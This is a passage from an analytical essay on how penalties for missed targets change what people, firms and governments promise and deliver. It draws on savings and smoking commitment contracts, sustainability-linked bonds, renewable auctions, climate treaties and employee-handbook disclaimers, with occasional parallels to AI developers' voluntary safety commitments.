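To test this account, John measured people's impatience and their awareness of it. She asked them to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between 200 pesos in a month and a larger sum in two months. About 17% were more impatient when the smaller sum was available immediately, which she took as a sign of present bias. To measure self-awareness, she asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. A large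 gap between the answers suggests that someone knows they tend to give in to temptation.

Among present-biased people, those who reported more temptation were less likely to sign, and those who did sign chose larger penalties, by about 22 to 23 pesos for each voucher of difference. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were more likely to sign and then default. When the marketers offered a second round, about two-thirds of the successful clients wanted to go again, compared with 29% of those who had defaulted. Her account predicts all of these results.

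Bad luck explains fewer of the defaults than one might expect. Households reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8% a week, but 31% of clients stopped paying right after the opening deposit. When a tropical storm hit the region in December 2012, 41 of the accounts were already in default. Distance from the bank didn't predict default.

The evidence that people chose small penalties and then defaulted is stronger than the evidence for why they did. John's test classed 22% of the defaulters as present-biased, only slightly more than the 17% in the whole sample. She suspects that the test missed many people, because about 36% of the sample took the earlier money every time, which doesn't show whether they were present-biased. Clients with little say over the household budget also defaulted more often, which suggests that some discovered only after signing that taking 150 pesos a week out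 of it caused arguments. John randomised the offer but not the size of the penalty, so we don't know whether a defaulting client would have kept saving with 1,000 pesos at stake.

Clients of the smoking contract also preferred low stakes. Giné and colleagues found that 90% of clients opened their accounts with the minimum of 50 pesos, including every client who later failed the test. After six months, the clients who passed had built up about 1,080 pesos on average and those who failed about 280. Larger stakes may have helped people quit, but people who were managing to stay off cigarettes also had more reason to keep paying in.

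### How hard a goal to set

The most direct evidence that people aim lower when money is at stake is in a footnote to John's paper. Clients could revise their savings plan when they made it binding, and their goals ended up about 20% lower than those of the comparison group, whose plans were not binding. The plans were the same length. Marketers had urged clients to be conservative, and the gap may partly reflect which people signed, but John attributes it to the revisions.

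Although the goals were lower, people saved far more towards them. Of the 582 people who had only an ordinary account, one reached the goal in their plan, compared with 51 of the 114 who had made their plan binding. In the terms used for AI developers, ambition fell by a fifth and delivery rose many times over. The account figures exaggerate the benefit, because people can pay for things without using that bank. In the comparison group, 41% later said they had bought what they were saving for, and the offer of a binding plan raised this by about 12 percentage points. That was still a clear improvement, though comparing only the written goals would have shown a decline.

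In other studies, the penalty was fixed and people chose only the goal. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, whose 2015 experiment John summarises, let data-entry workers choose a pay contract with a daily output target. Missing the target halved a worker's earnings for that day, and meeting it earned nothing extra. Workers took this contract 36% of the time and met the target 97% of the time. John describes the targets as conservative. In an older experiment, MBA students could set binding deadlines for their essays, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. They met all of them, but according to Giné and colleagues they didn't necessarily choose the best ones.

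In bets on losing weight, the average bettor staked $143, far more than the Philippine savers did, and only 20% won. Winners of these bets presumably got back more than their stake, and probably more for a harder goal, so bettors had a reason to aim high that the data-entry workers lacked. In gym pledges, the researchers fixed the goal and people chose the stake. The table gives the figures John collected from these studies, along with her own.

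| Goal | What people lost by missing it | Signed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save in regular instalments | A penalty they chose, usually the minimum | 27% | 45% |
| Pass a nicotine test after six months | Their deposit | 11% | 34% |
| Never go 14 days without visiting the gym | A stake averaging $58 | 12% | 63% |
| Lose weight | A bet averaging $143 | Not known | 20% |
| Meet a self-chosen daily target for data entry | Half the day's earnings | 36% | 97% |
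| Meet self-chosen deadlines for essays | 1% of the grade for each day late | 68% | 100% |

The table gives mixed support to the model in the last section, in which a firm facing a small forfeit promises a lot and often breaks its word, while a firm facing a large one promises only what it will deliver. The savers and the data-entry workers fit that pattern, but the students and the bettors don't. The students faced a tiny penalty and never missed a deadline, and the bettors staked a lot and mostly lost. The studies also differ in the people, the task and the country.

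So the evidence that people set themselves loose goals is weaker than the evidence that they choose low stakes. In two trials, most people chose the minimum stake when they could have chosen more. The evidence for loose goals is John's footnote and two studies in which people nearly always succeeded, which could also happen if the goals were demanding and the penalties worked. None of these studies randomly varied the size of the penalty and recorded what goals people then set, which would settle the question. John's list also doesn't include a study of stickK, a website that offers such contracts. Its users' choices might show which goals go with which stakes, but not what the same people would have aimed for with nothing at risk.

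*Who Chooses Commitment* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 8 times in the next four weeks, then made the same choice for 12 and 16 visits. For the 8-visit goal, 64% of members risked the $80, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16. The researchers set these goals, but members who picked their own would presumably have varied in a similar way, with many choosing a goal below the hardest.

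### What a signature shows

Economists have often treated signing such a contract as proof that people know they have a self-control problem and want help with it. Carrera and colleagues tested this by also offering the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Someone who wants to exercise more has no use for it, and someone who plans to stay at home would do at least as well with the certain $80. Yet between 27% and 34% of members accepted, and about half of those who signed up to go more also signed up to go less, which makes no sense as a way of controlling oneself.

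Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudge what these contracts are worth, and that some like to say yes or feel that they should. Even random mistakes can produce many signatures. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will sign, and most of those who sign won't want it.

Carrera and colleagues' other results partly support John's account. From members' forecasts, their actual visits and how much they would pay for various incentives, they estimated that members valued future benefits at about 55% of present ones but expected to value them at 84%. John's theory depends on this kind of partial awareness. They also showed some members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members were less likely to sign up to go more, and in John's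 theory people who know their weakness also stay away. But the members who signed up were about as present-biased as the rest, and about as aware of it, so signing up was a poor guide to who needed help.

The contracts raised attendance by 3.5 visits over the four weeks among members whom Carrera and colleagues randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition. But the people who signed were worse off on average, by $8 to $19 depending on the goal. The researchers reported that many missed the threshold and lost the money, while others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end. Paying people a little for each visit would have produced the same increase in attendance with less wasted effort.

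Results from one gym may not apply elsewhere. The members were risking the researchers' money, which probably explains why so many more of them signed than in the smoking trials. They also made the decision only once, about an unfamiliar contract. Among the data-entry workers, those with more present bias did become more likely to sign, but only after trying the contracts repeatedly.

AI developers also sign voluntary commitments for reasons other than wanting to be bound, for example because a president invites them to. So the number of companies that sign is weak evidence of how many intend to change what they do.

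### From a person to a firm

John's savers broke their promises because they misjudged themselves, whereas the firm in the last section's model knew its odds exactly and overpromised because it gained by doing so. Both cases produce a small forfeit and many broken promises, but they call for different remedies. Better information might help the savers, but it would not change what the firm promises.

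A company with lawyers is less likely to make some of the mistakes the savers made. John's accounts had an escape clause that let a client close the account and keep all her savings after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the area. None of the 63 clients who defaulted used the clause, even though serious illness of an earner in the household was one predictor of default. A company facing a fine would be unlikely to overlook a clause like that, and its lawyers would probably have helped to write it.

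The savers also had no audience to impress. A woman who promised to save 2,400 pesos would have gained nothing by promising more than she expected to save. A company may get credit for a promise long before it has to keep it, so it has a reason to aim high that most of these experiments leave out. The weight-loss bets come closest to including that reason, if the bookmaker did pay more for harder goals, and four in five of those bettors fell short.

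People in these experiments also couldn't choose the wording of their promises. A smoker couldn't promise to "take appropriate steps towards" not smoking, and the bank used a test strip to decide who had passed. Clients in John's study could choose how much to save, but not what counted as a missed instalment. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would have made vaguer promises to protect their deposits if they could, which may be the easiest response for companies.

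Companies may have something like a self-control problem. The executives who write a safety promise may mean to keep it but underestimate how hard that will be when a launch is two weeks away. If so, they would make the mistake John describes and accept a forfeit too small to hold them to it. The savings data don't show that companies behave this way. An insincere company would also want a small forfeit, so most developers that could set their own forfeits would probably choose the minimum allowed, as 80% of John's clients did.

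The largest difference for AI developers may be that they have rivals. Most people aren't more tempted to smoke because someone else is smoking, but one of the smokers in the Philippines was. She worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her free cigarettes, and she told the researchers she had resisted for fear of losing her savings. She passed the test, got her money back, and later relapsed. Of the 29 signers who passed at six months, only 14 passed the surprise test six months later. An AI developer would face more pressure to break a promise each time a competitor released a stronger model, and the penalty would have to stay in place for as long as the competition lasted.

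## How companies and governments set targets when missing them costs money

Unlike the savers and smokers in the last section, companies and governments make promises to an audience that may reward them, and they often set both the target and the penalty. They do this when they sell bonds whose interest rate depends on their environmental record, bid for contracts to build wind farms, and sign climate treaties. In each case, the penalty might lead them to promise less or deliver more, or it might only attract those who would have met the target anyway.

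### Bonds that cost more after a missed target

A company that sells a sustainability-linked bond can spend the money on anything, but it must pay investors more interest if it misses a target that it chose. In October 2020, for example, the Italian power company Enel sold a seven-year bond paying 1% a year and promised that renewables would make up 60% of its generating capacity by 2022. Missing the target would have raised the rate to 1.25% until the bond matured. Enel reached 63% and went on paying 1%, according to *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022).

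Companies can choose any increase in interest, or step-up, but most choose the same one as Enel. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined 208 of these bonds for the World Bank Group. Of the bonds whose only penalty was a step-up, 60% had one of exactly 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The average interest rate on bonds with step-ups was 2.61%, so missing a target would typically raise the interest by about a tenth. Ul Haq and Doumbia found no clear reason why companies had settled on 25 basis points.

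One reason may be that investors pay more for a bond that has a penalty, but no more if the penalty is larger. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq) studied 561 bonds from 2019 to 2025. Companies that included a step-up borrowed more cheaply than similar companies that didn't, but a larger step-up didn't increase the discount. *Who pays for sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) also found no relationship between the size of the step-up and the discount.

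A company that doubled its penalty would therefore take twice the risk without getting a better price for its bonds. The sceptical audience in the earlier model rewarded a larger penalty because it made the promise more believable. Bond investors apparently don't make that calculation, so companies have little reason to offer more than the customary penalty. Lefournier (2023) argues in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that no combination of step-up size and timing can lower a company's borrowing costs by much.

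### Late tests and early repayment

A company can also shrink the penalty by testing the target late, because the higher rate applies only from the test date until the bond matures. In November 2020 the cement company Holcim sold an €850 million bond with a step-up of 75 basis points, three times the usual size, but the target is for 2030 and the bond matures in 2031. If the higher rate applies for one year, a miss would cost Holcim about €6.4 million, the same as a step-up of 25 basis points lasting three years.

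Ul Haq and Doumbia found that the average test date for a step-up came 57% of the way through the bond's life. A few bonds lower the interest rate if the company succeeds, which gives the company a reason to want an early test. Their average test date came 36% of the way through. Larger step-ups also had later tests, with each extra 25 basis points associated with a delay of about 11% of the bond's life.

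For a ten-year bond with the average test date, a step-up of 25 basis points would cost 1.1% of the amount borrowed. Doubling the step-up would raise that to 2.2% if the date stayed the same, but only to 1.6% with the later date that usually accompanies a larger step-up, which cancels about half of the increase. Companies with high carbon emissions also tended to choose later dates. Some may have been copying a company-wide target for 2030, but that wouldn't explain why bonds with larger penalties had later test dates.

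A company can also avoid the penalty by repaying the bond before the higher rate applies. Of the bonds in the World Bank sample, 65% allowed early repayment, compared with 12% of ordinary corporate bonds. Most of these clauses didn't help companies avoid the penalty, because the company could repay only in the last three months or had to compensate investors for lost interest. The other 40 bonds, or 19% of the sample, had clauses that could help. Fewer than half of the step-up bonds in this group charged extra for repaying with the target unmet. The average charge was 15 basis points, paid once, while the average step-up was 31 basis points, paid every year.

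It is less clear that companies included these clauses to avoid the penalty. Companies with weak credit ratings used them most, and such companies often keep the right to repay ordinary bonds early too. Bonds with larger penalties were no more likely to include the clauses. It would also be easy to stop companies from avoiding the penalty by repaying early. Some bonds charge a lump sum at maturity instead of a step-up, and all of those in the sample required the company to pay it in full if it repaid early without meeting the target.

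### Whether a company can gain by failing

A company that breaks a promise might still save money if investors accepted a lower interest rate in return for the promise. Kölbel and Lambillon tested this by comparing 145 sustainability-linked bonds with matched ordinary bonds from the same companies. On average, the companies saved $7.1 million in interest over the life of the bond and risked a penalty of at most $4.1 million, a difference the researchers called a "free lunch".

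Savings exceeded the maximum penalty for only 64 of the 145 bonds, so a minority of bonds with large savings must have pulled the average up. The estimate of savings also rests on a 9-basis-point difference in interest rates that could be due to chance, although the difference was larger and statistically significant after adjusting for changes in market conditions. Bonds sold in 2021 had a clear discount of at least 31 basis points, but bonds sold in the first half of 2022 had none.

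A company's first sustainability-linked bond earned a discount about 30 basis points larger than its later ones. Kölbel and Lambillon suggest that investors wanted bonds of this kind and didn't look closely at the terms. These investors resemble the audience that believes promises in the earlier model, at least for a year or two. Berrada and colleagues found something similar. They calculated what each bond would be worth if the company were certain to miss its target and pay the penalty, and 36% of the bonds sold for more than that. The prices of those bonds tended to fall over the next 20 trading days.

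### How demanding the targets are

The evidence about the targets themselves is weaker than the evidence about penalties. Ul Haq and Doumbia left the question out of their study. De Witte (2026), in *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*, says a target's ambition is hard to observe and that targets often leave out emissions from a company's suppliers and customers, which are usually the larger share. Companies that set hard targets also have no agreed way to prove to investors that the targets are hard.

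The Climate Bonds Initiative found that more than 80% of 768 sustainability-linked bonds were not aligned with global climate goals, according to InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*. But a target can fall short of those goals and still require more than the company would otherwise have done. To find out whether the penalty lowered the target, researchers would have to compare it with targets that similar companies set with no penalty for missing them, which none of these studies does.

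In July 2026 Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition* announced that the supermarket had reached 68% on its greenhouse-gas measure, above the required 60%, so the interest rate on a €750 million bond would stay the same. This result doesn't show whether Tesco set an easy target or worked hard to beat a difficult one.

Companies miss targets fairly often. Long and colleagues examined 531 yearly progress reports that gave a clear status, and 58% showed a missed target or delayed progress. In Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition*, however, an executive at the investment firm PIMCO said that most bonds with a 2025 test date remained on track. Both can be true, since a company that is behind one year may catch up, and the two groups of bonds differ. But if 58% of the reports showed misses or delays, many of the targets can't have been trivial.

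### Enel's missed target

Enel, the largest issuer of bonds whose interest rate rises if the company misses a target, missed one in 2023. It had promised to reduce its emissions per unit of electricity, and the miss raised the interest rate on ten bonds by 25 basis points. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that those ten made up about a third of Enel's €29.5 billion of such debt. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, estimated the extra interest at roughly €25 million a year, about 1% of Enel's interest bill. The total could reach about €96 million if all the bonds ran to maturity.

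After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies burn more coal than planned to prevent shortages. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* reported that this caused Enel to miss its target, and argued that Enel therefore hadn't lost face. The fine and the risk to Enel's reputation could have done little to prevent the miss, because the governments had left the company little choice. Enel paid the fine without trying to avoid it, and GlobalCapital saw the miss as evidence against the charge that companies only set targets they are sure to hit.

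On the day of the announcement, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond without the target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Investors who hold such a bond gain when the company misses its target. Williamson saw the same problem with hostages that are valuable to the holder. Bondholders, however, can't do much to make a power company miss a climate target.

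Enel had made the same promise to its banks, with a smaller penalty for breaking it. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that missing the target raised the interest rate on a €13.5 billion credit facility by only 5 basis points. A company uncomfortable with the penalty on public bonds can therefore make a similar promise privately and risk less.

### Whether the bonds cut emissions

The best evidence that the bonds led companies to deliver more comes from Berrada and colleagues, who compared companies that issued them with companies that didn't. After issuing a bond, companies cut their emissions per dollar of revenue about 7 percentage points a year faster than the others. The average cut across all companies was about 6% a year, so this roughly doubled the pace. Before issuing bonds, these companies had not been cutting emissions unusually fast.

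Their model shows how large a penalty has to be to make a company spend money on meeting its target. Suppose that spending €10 million would raise the company's chance of meeting the target from 40% to 80%. This cuts its chance of paying the penalty by 40 percentage points, so, ignoring interest, the penalty has to exceed €25 million for the spending to pay off. In general, the company spends the money if *G(p₁ − p₀)/(1 + R) > f*, where *G* is the penalty, *p₁* and *p₀* are the chances of success with and without the spending, *R* is the interest rate and *f* is the cost.

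Berrada and colleagues concluded that the average company's penalty was large enough, which is hard to reconcile with Kölbel and Lambillon's figures. A penalty of $4.1 million could justify at most $4.1 million of spending, even if the spending turned certain failure into certain success, and that is little for a large industrial company. More probably, some companies issued the bonds because they had just decided to cut emissions. The lack of a difference beforehand doesn't rule this out, since a company may adopt a plan and sell the bond in the same year. Publicity might also have added to the penalty.

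The cuts are less impressive on other measures. Berrada and colleagues found no significant effect on companies' total emissions when they compared each company with its own past, nor on the level of emissions per dollar of revenue. Their estimates of the effect on the yearly change in total emissions were mostly negative but not consistently significant. Emissions per dollar also fall when a company raises its prices, and many of the issuers were utilities and producers of basic materials, whose prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022.

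### What companies did after the misses

More companies have since missed their targets. The Greek utility Public Power Corporation and the Polish refiner PKN Orlen were among the early cases, according to GlobalCapital. The Swiss power producer Axpo later missed renewable-capacity targets on three bonds (Net Zero Investor, *Swiss energy producer Axpo misses SLB targets, triggers coupon step-up*). By 2025, vehicle rental firms, housing associations and manufacturers had also missed targets (IPE, 2025).

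If penalties lead companies to promise less, the effect should show up about now. *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough*, an article in the trade magazine IPE, forecast that issuers would set "more realistic ambitions" after the missed targets. This is not a measurement, but it matches what the earlier model predicts when a penalty starts to cost firms more than they expected.

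Many companies have stopped making the promise at all. European companies issued €16 billion of sustainability-linked bonds in 2025, the least since 2019, according to the *ESG Finance Report Q4 2025* from AFME, the trade body for European financial markets. De Witte reports that EU issuance has fallen by more than two-thirds since its 2021 peak, and that these bonds made up 0.8% of the money EU issuers raised from bonds in 2025. Green bonds, which restrict how a company spends the money but carry no penalty for missing a target, made up 15.8%. Green bond issuance in Europe also fell in 2025, but only slightly by comparison. The disappearing discount probably explains much of the decline in sustainability-linked bonds, since a company that earns nothing for a promise has no reason to risk a penalty. Fear of missing targets may explain some of the rest.

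A developer that posted a safety bond would also have to choose the size of the stake and the date of the test. If its audience rewarded it for posting a bond and ignored the terms, it could choose a small stake and a late test without losing anything.

### Bidding to build wind and solar farms

Renewable-energy auctions come closer to Williamson's hostage, because some governments make bidders put down a deposit. Developers bid a price for the electricity from a new wind or solar farm, and the lowest bids win contracts. A lower bid is a more ambitious promise because the developer has to build the project for less. Developers often learn the project's cost only after winning, once they have planning permission and firm quotes for equipment.

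If a developer can abandon a project for free, it can win the bidding and then build only if costs turn out low. Suppose a wind farm's cost is equally likely to be anything from £40 to £80 per megawatt-hour generated, and bidders compete until they expect to break even. If abandoning the project costs the equivalent of £*D* per megawatt-hour, where *D* is at most 20, the winning bid is 40 + √(80*D*) − *D* pounds per megawatt-hour.

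| Penalty for not building | Winning bid | Chance that the project is built |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £40 | Almost 0% |
| £5 | £55 | 50% |
| £20 | £60 | 100% |

A larger penalty leads companies to bid higher prices but makes them more likely to build the wind farm. The electricity offered at £40 would never have been generated, so comparing only the bids would wrongly suggest that the penalty had made electricity more expensive.

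Britain's early renewable energy auctions didn't penalise winners who failed to build. The government held five rounds in England and Wales between 1990 and 1998 under the Non-Fossil Fuel Obligation, and the average winning price fell from 4.35 pence per kilowatt-hour in the third round to 2.71 pence in the fifth. *Renewable Energy Policy in the UK 1990–2003* (Mitchell and Connor, 2004) describes how developers left much of the winning capacity unbuilt. Only about a third was built across the five rounds, and the share was smallest in the last rounds, where bids were lowest. The lack of a penalty was one cause, but local planners also refused many wind farms, and bidders in the later rounds had several years to build, so they could bet on turbines becoming cheaper.

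Britain's current auctions, which began in 2014, use a temporary ban instead of a cash bond. A developer that wins and then doesn't sign, or misses an early spending milestone, can't enter the same site in another auction for a period. Developers have built most of the capacity from the first round. But in 2022 the Swedish company Vattenfall won a contract for an offshore wind farm, Norfolk Boreas, at £37.35 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices, and a year later it halted the project, saying that costs had risen by up to 40%. Two months after that, no offshore wind developer bid in the next auction, because the government's maximum price was too low. As in the earlier model, developers stopped making promises they could no longer afford to keep.

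From 2015, Germany required winners of its auctions for ground-mounted solar farms to post a deposit of up to €50 per kilowatt, which they lost if they didn't build. They built more than 90% of the capacity from the early rounds. The average winning price fell from 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first round to 4.33 cents in early 2018. The deposit didn't stop bidders from promising lower prices, because solar panels became cheaper fast enough to outweigh it.

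In Germany's 2017 onshore wind auctions, community energy companies could bid before they had a permit, put down a smaller initial deposit, and take about two years longer to build. These companies, some backed by professional developers, won more than 90% of the capacity in each of that year's three rounds. The average price fell from 5.71 cents per kilowatt-hour in May to 3.82 cents in November, and most of the capacity was never built. The government then required every bidder to have a permit, and by October 2018 the average price had risen to 6.26 cents.

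Germany changed several rules at once, so we can't say how much of the difference the deposit made. The permit probably mattered more, since it removed bidders who hadn't done the early work. Competition also weakened in 2018 because few projects had permits, which would have raised prices regardless of the deposit. Still, the pattern fits the option example. It is the clearest case here of firms promising less when promises cost more to make and to break, and the less ambitious promises delivered more.

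That was possible in these auctions because the government could see whether a wind farm existed, and because a developer who bid a high price lost the contract to a lower bidder. AI developers don't compete for anything by promising the most safety, so a penalty could lead them to promise less, with no rival's better offer pushing them to promise more.

### Treaties that everyone keeps

Governments rarely put up money that they would lose by breaking a treaty, and they keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s, some scholars of international relations concluded that penalties were mostly unnecessary. They thought countries usually failed to comply because the terms were ambiguous or because they lacked the means, and that helping them worked better than punishing them.

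Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, replied that countries might comply because the treaties required little. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what countries would have done without it. A deeper treaty requires each country to give up more, so a country gains more by cheating and a larger punishment is needed to deter it. High compliance without punishment may therefore show only that countries avoid deep treaties.

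The penalty needed to enforce a promise grows quickly with the size of the promise, as an example with ten identical countries shows. Each unit of emissions that one country cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone would cut 1 unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gained. The group would be best off if each country cut 10 units. But a country that had promised *q* units would be (*q* − 1)²/2 better off cutting only 1, so the penalty has to be at least that large.

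| Each country promises to cut | Each country's gain if all comply | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 40.5 |

Without a penalty, the countries could sign a treaty to cut 1 unit each and comply perfectly, but it would achieve nothing because they would have cut that much anyway. A treaty to cut 4 units each would reduce emissions more, even if half the countries broke it. An AI developer's record of kept promises likewise means little unless we know what the developer would have done without them.

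The argument doesn't prove that any particular treaty is shallow, and it can be hard to establish what a country would have done without the treaty. Treaties can also start shallow and become deeper. The 1987 Montreal Protocol first required its members to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and three years later they agreed to phase the chemicals out. It also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so countries faced a penalty for staying out as well as for cheating.

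### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the emissions of developed countries for 2008 to 2012, and its members later agreed on a penalty. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%, and couldn't sell emission permits in the meantime. The deduction would come out of a future allowance that countries hadn't yet negotiated, so a country could offset it by asking for a looser limit or avoid it by declining one. Japan and Russia accepted no limits for the second period.

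Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

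Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol met their limits, and that only nine needed to buy permits or credits to do so. Together the 36 emitted far less than their limits allowed, largely because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990, before the limits were set. The 2008 financial crisis also lowered emissions.

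Kyoto's perfect compliance record came partly from countries that were already on course to meet their targets and partly from the withdrawal of Canada, which wasn't. The protocol may still have reduced emissions in some countries, such as those that adopted carbon pricing to meet it, but the compliance rate doesn't measure that. Canada's exit doesn't show that the penalty had no effect, because without a penalty Canada might have stayed and quietly missed its target. The penalty seems to have changed how Canada broke its promise, but it probably had little effect on Canada's emissions.

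### The Paris pledges and an experiment on review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing targets. Each country sets its own target and submits a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. Others review its progress, and a committee helps countries that fall behind but can't punish them, so a country that misses its target loses only some reputation. Nearly every country joined, including large emitters such as China and India that had no limits under Kyoto.

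If penalties hold promises down, removing them should lead to higher promises and a larger gap between promise and delivery. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* is consistent with this. It estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century if countries met their Paris pledges in full, and by 2.8 °C under the policies then in place. But the Paris pledges came from more countries than Kyoto's, at a time when clean energy was cheaper, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

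*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of players proposed a collective target, each player pledged an amount, and each then decided how much money to contribute towards avoiding a loss that would hit the whole group. The pledges were not binding. In some groups, players also reviewed one another's behaviour, which exposed them to criticism but cost them no money.

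Being reviewed led groups to propose higher targets and players to pledge more, but it had little effect on what they contributed, so the gap between pledges and contributions grew. A player who feels watched can win approval immediately by pledging more, but when the contribution is due, keeping the money is worth more to them than a good review.

The players were strangers risking modest sums, while governments deal with each other for decades, so review may have more force among countries than it did in the laboratory. The experiment also compared review with no review, not with a fine, so it can't show how a financial penalty would have affected the pledges. But review improved the ambition of the pledges more than anything else, so judging a review system by that ambition could be misleading.

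## How wording changes when broken promises become punishable

Enel and the other bond issuers chose to put money at stake. A court or a new law can also attach a penalty to promises a company published years earlier. The company can then delete a promise, soften its verbs, or add a disclaimer that it isn't binding. Once California could fine AI developers, they could do any of these or keep separate documents. American employers, Canadian oil companies and website owners faced similar choices earlier.

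### Job security in employee handbooks

American employers can normally fire a worker at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid, a rule called employment at will. But by the 1970s, some large companies had handbooks that promised to fire people only for good cause. Charles Toussaint asked about job security when he interviewed for a management job at the insurer Blue Cross in Michigan. He testified that the company told him he could stay as long as he did his job, and handed him a manual with a policy of releasing employees "for just cause only". Blue Cross fired him five years later, and a jury awarded him $72,835.52.

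In *Toussaint v. Blue Cross* (1980), the Supreme Court of Michigan upheld the award, ruling that a company's policy statements could bind it even if neither side had signed them and the company could change them without notice. Employers had warned that large firms would no longer be able to issue policy statements. The court replied that companies could tell workers that policies might change, or ask recruits to acknowledge that the company could dismiss them at will.

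New Jersey's highest court followed in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985). The drug company had fired an engineer, Richard Woolley, without going through the steps in its personnel manual, and argued that the manual only expressed its philosophy. The judges ruled that the manual could be a binding contract, although they accepted that the company had "almost invariably honored" it while believing it had no legal duty to do so. They added that a company could avoid this problem by stating prominently in its manual that "the employer promises nothing" and can fire anyone with or without good cause.

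Employers took the advice. Western Michigan University's *Employee Handbook Preface*, for example, says the handbook does not guarantee employment for any definite period and rescinds any earlier assurances about job security. The New Jersey Courts instruct juries that a disclaimer needs no particular wording but has to be straightforward. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review have reminded companies to check that their disclaimers are clear and prominent.

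The number of employers that changed their wording because of the rulings is harder to establish. Sutton and Dobbin's *The Two Faces of Governance* (1996) covers how American firms responded to legal uncertainty between 1955 and 1985, including by adopting at-will clauses. But courts developed most of the exceptions to employment at will in the 1980s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001), so the study could capture only the start of the response. J. Hoult Verkerke's *An Empirical Perspective on Indefinite Term Employment Contracts* (1995) surveyed employers in five states and found that 52% had documents stating that employment was at will, while 15% promised to fire only for cause. The survey has no earlier figure for comparison, and some of the 52% may never have promised anything else.

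The penalty also became weaker. Michigan's court decided in 1989 that an employer could replace a for-cause policy with an at-will one if it gave reasonable notice, a question that New Jersey's judges had left open. According to Reynolds and Reynolds, who were critical of the earlier rulings, the Michigan court found two years later in *Rowe v. Montgomery Ward* that an employer's verbal statements and handbook had not created an expectation that it would dismiss workers only for cause. By then a company in Michigan could withdraw a promise by giving reasonable notice, much like the firm in the earlier model that lowers its promise before it has to keep it.

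### Whether workers lost more than words

A disclaimer should make it harder for an employer to recruit. Wayland, Clay and Payne (1993), in *Employment-at-Will Statements*, surveyed job seekers, who said they would prefer employers that left such statements out of the application process. Applicants thought the statements suggested more risk and less concern for employees. But the survey measured attitudes, and many workers may not notice or understand a disclaimer. Newswise's *Employees don't understand legal rights in firings* describes a 1996 survey of people in the St. Louis area who had recently lost their jobs. Fewer than 10% correctly answered more than half of the questions about their rights, and a large majority overestimated how much the law protected workers.

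These workers resemble the audience in the earlier model that takes promises at face value. If they already believed that an employer needed a good reason to fire them, they learned nothing new from a promise to that effect, and a disclaimer took away something they didn't know they had. By contrast, chief executives of the largest American companies have lawyers to read their contracts and are best placed to understand such a promise, and they almost always negotiate a payment if the company dismisses them without good cause.

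Employers may also have changed their documents but treated workers much as before, or even better. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, cites a survey of companies with at least 100 employees, in which the share with complaint procedures for non-union staff rose from 10–15% in 1979 to about a third in 1984. No law directly required these procedures. Sutton, Dobbin and colleagues (1994), in *The Legalization of the Workplace*, followed nearly 300 employers from 1955 to 1985 to study why they adopted disciplinary hearings and grievance procedures. They focused on uncertainty about what the government's equal-opportunity rules required, and on the personnel professions that offered such procedures as a solution.

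Disclaiming any promises doesn't protect an employer under discrimination law, because it can't fire someone for their race whatever its handbook contains. A record of fair hearings, however, may help it in court. Under handbook law, the duty came from the employer's own words, so the employer could end the duty by changing them. A firm could reasonably give workers a hearing while reserving the right to fire them without one.

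The rulings did change companies' behaviour, in ways that handbooks alone wouldn't show. Autor (2000), in *Outsourcing at Will*, studied temporary-help agencies, which employ workers and send them to other firms. Jobs at these agencies grew by 11% a year between 1979 and 1995, five times as fast as other non-farm employment. In states whose courts recognised implied promises of job security, they grew about 22% more than they otherwise would have. A firm that uses agency workers avoids making them any promise. Counting the handbooks that still promise job security therefore misses these workers, although they may have lost more of it than anyone else.

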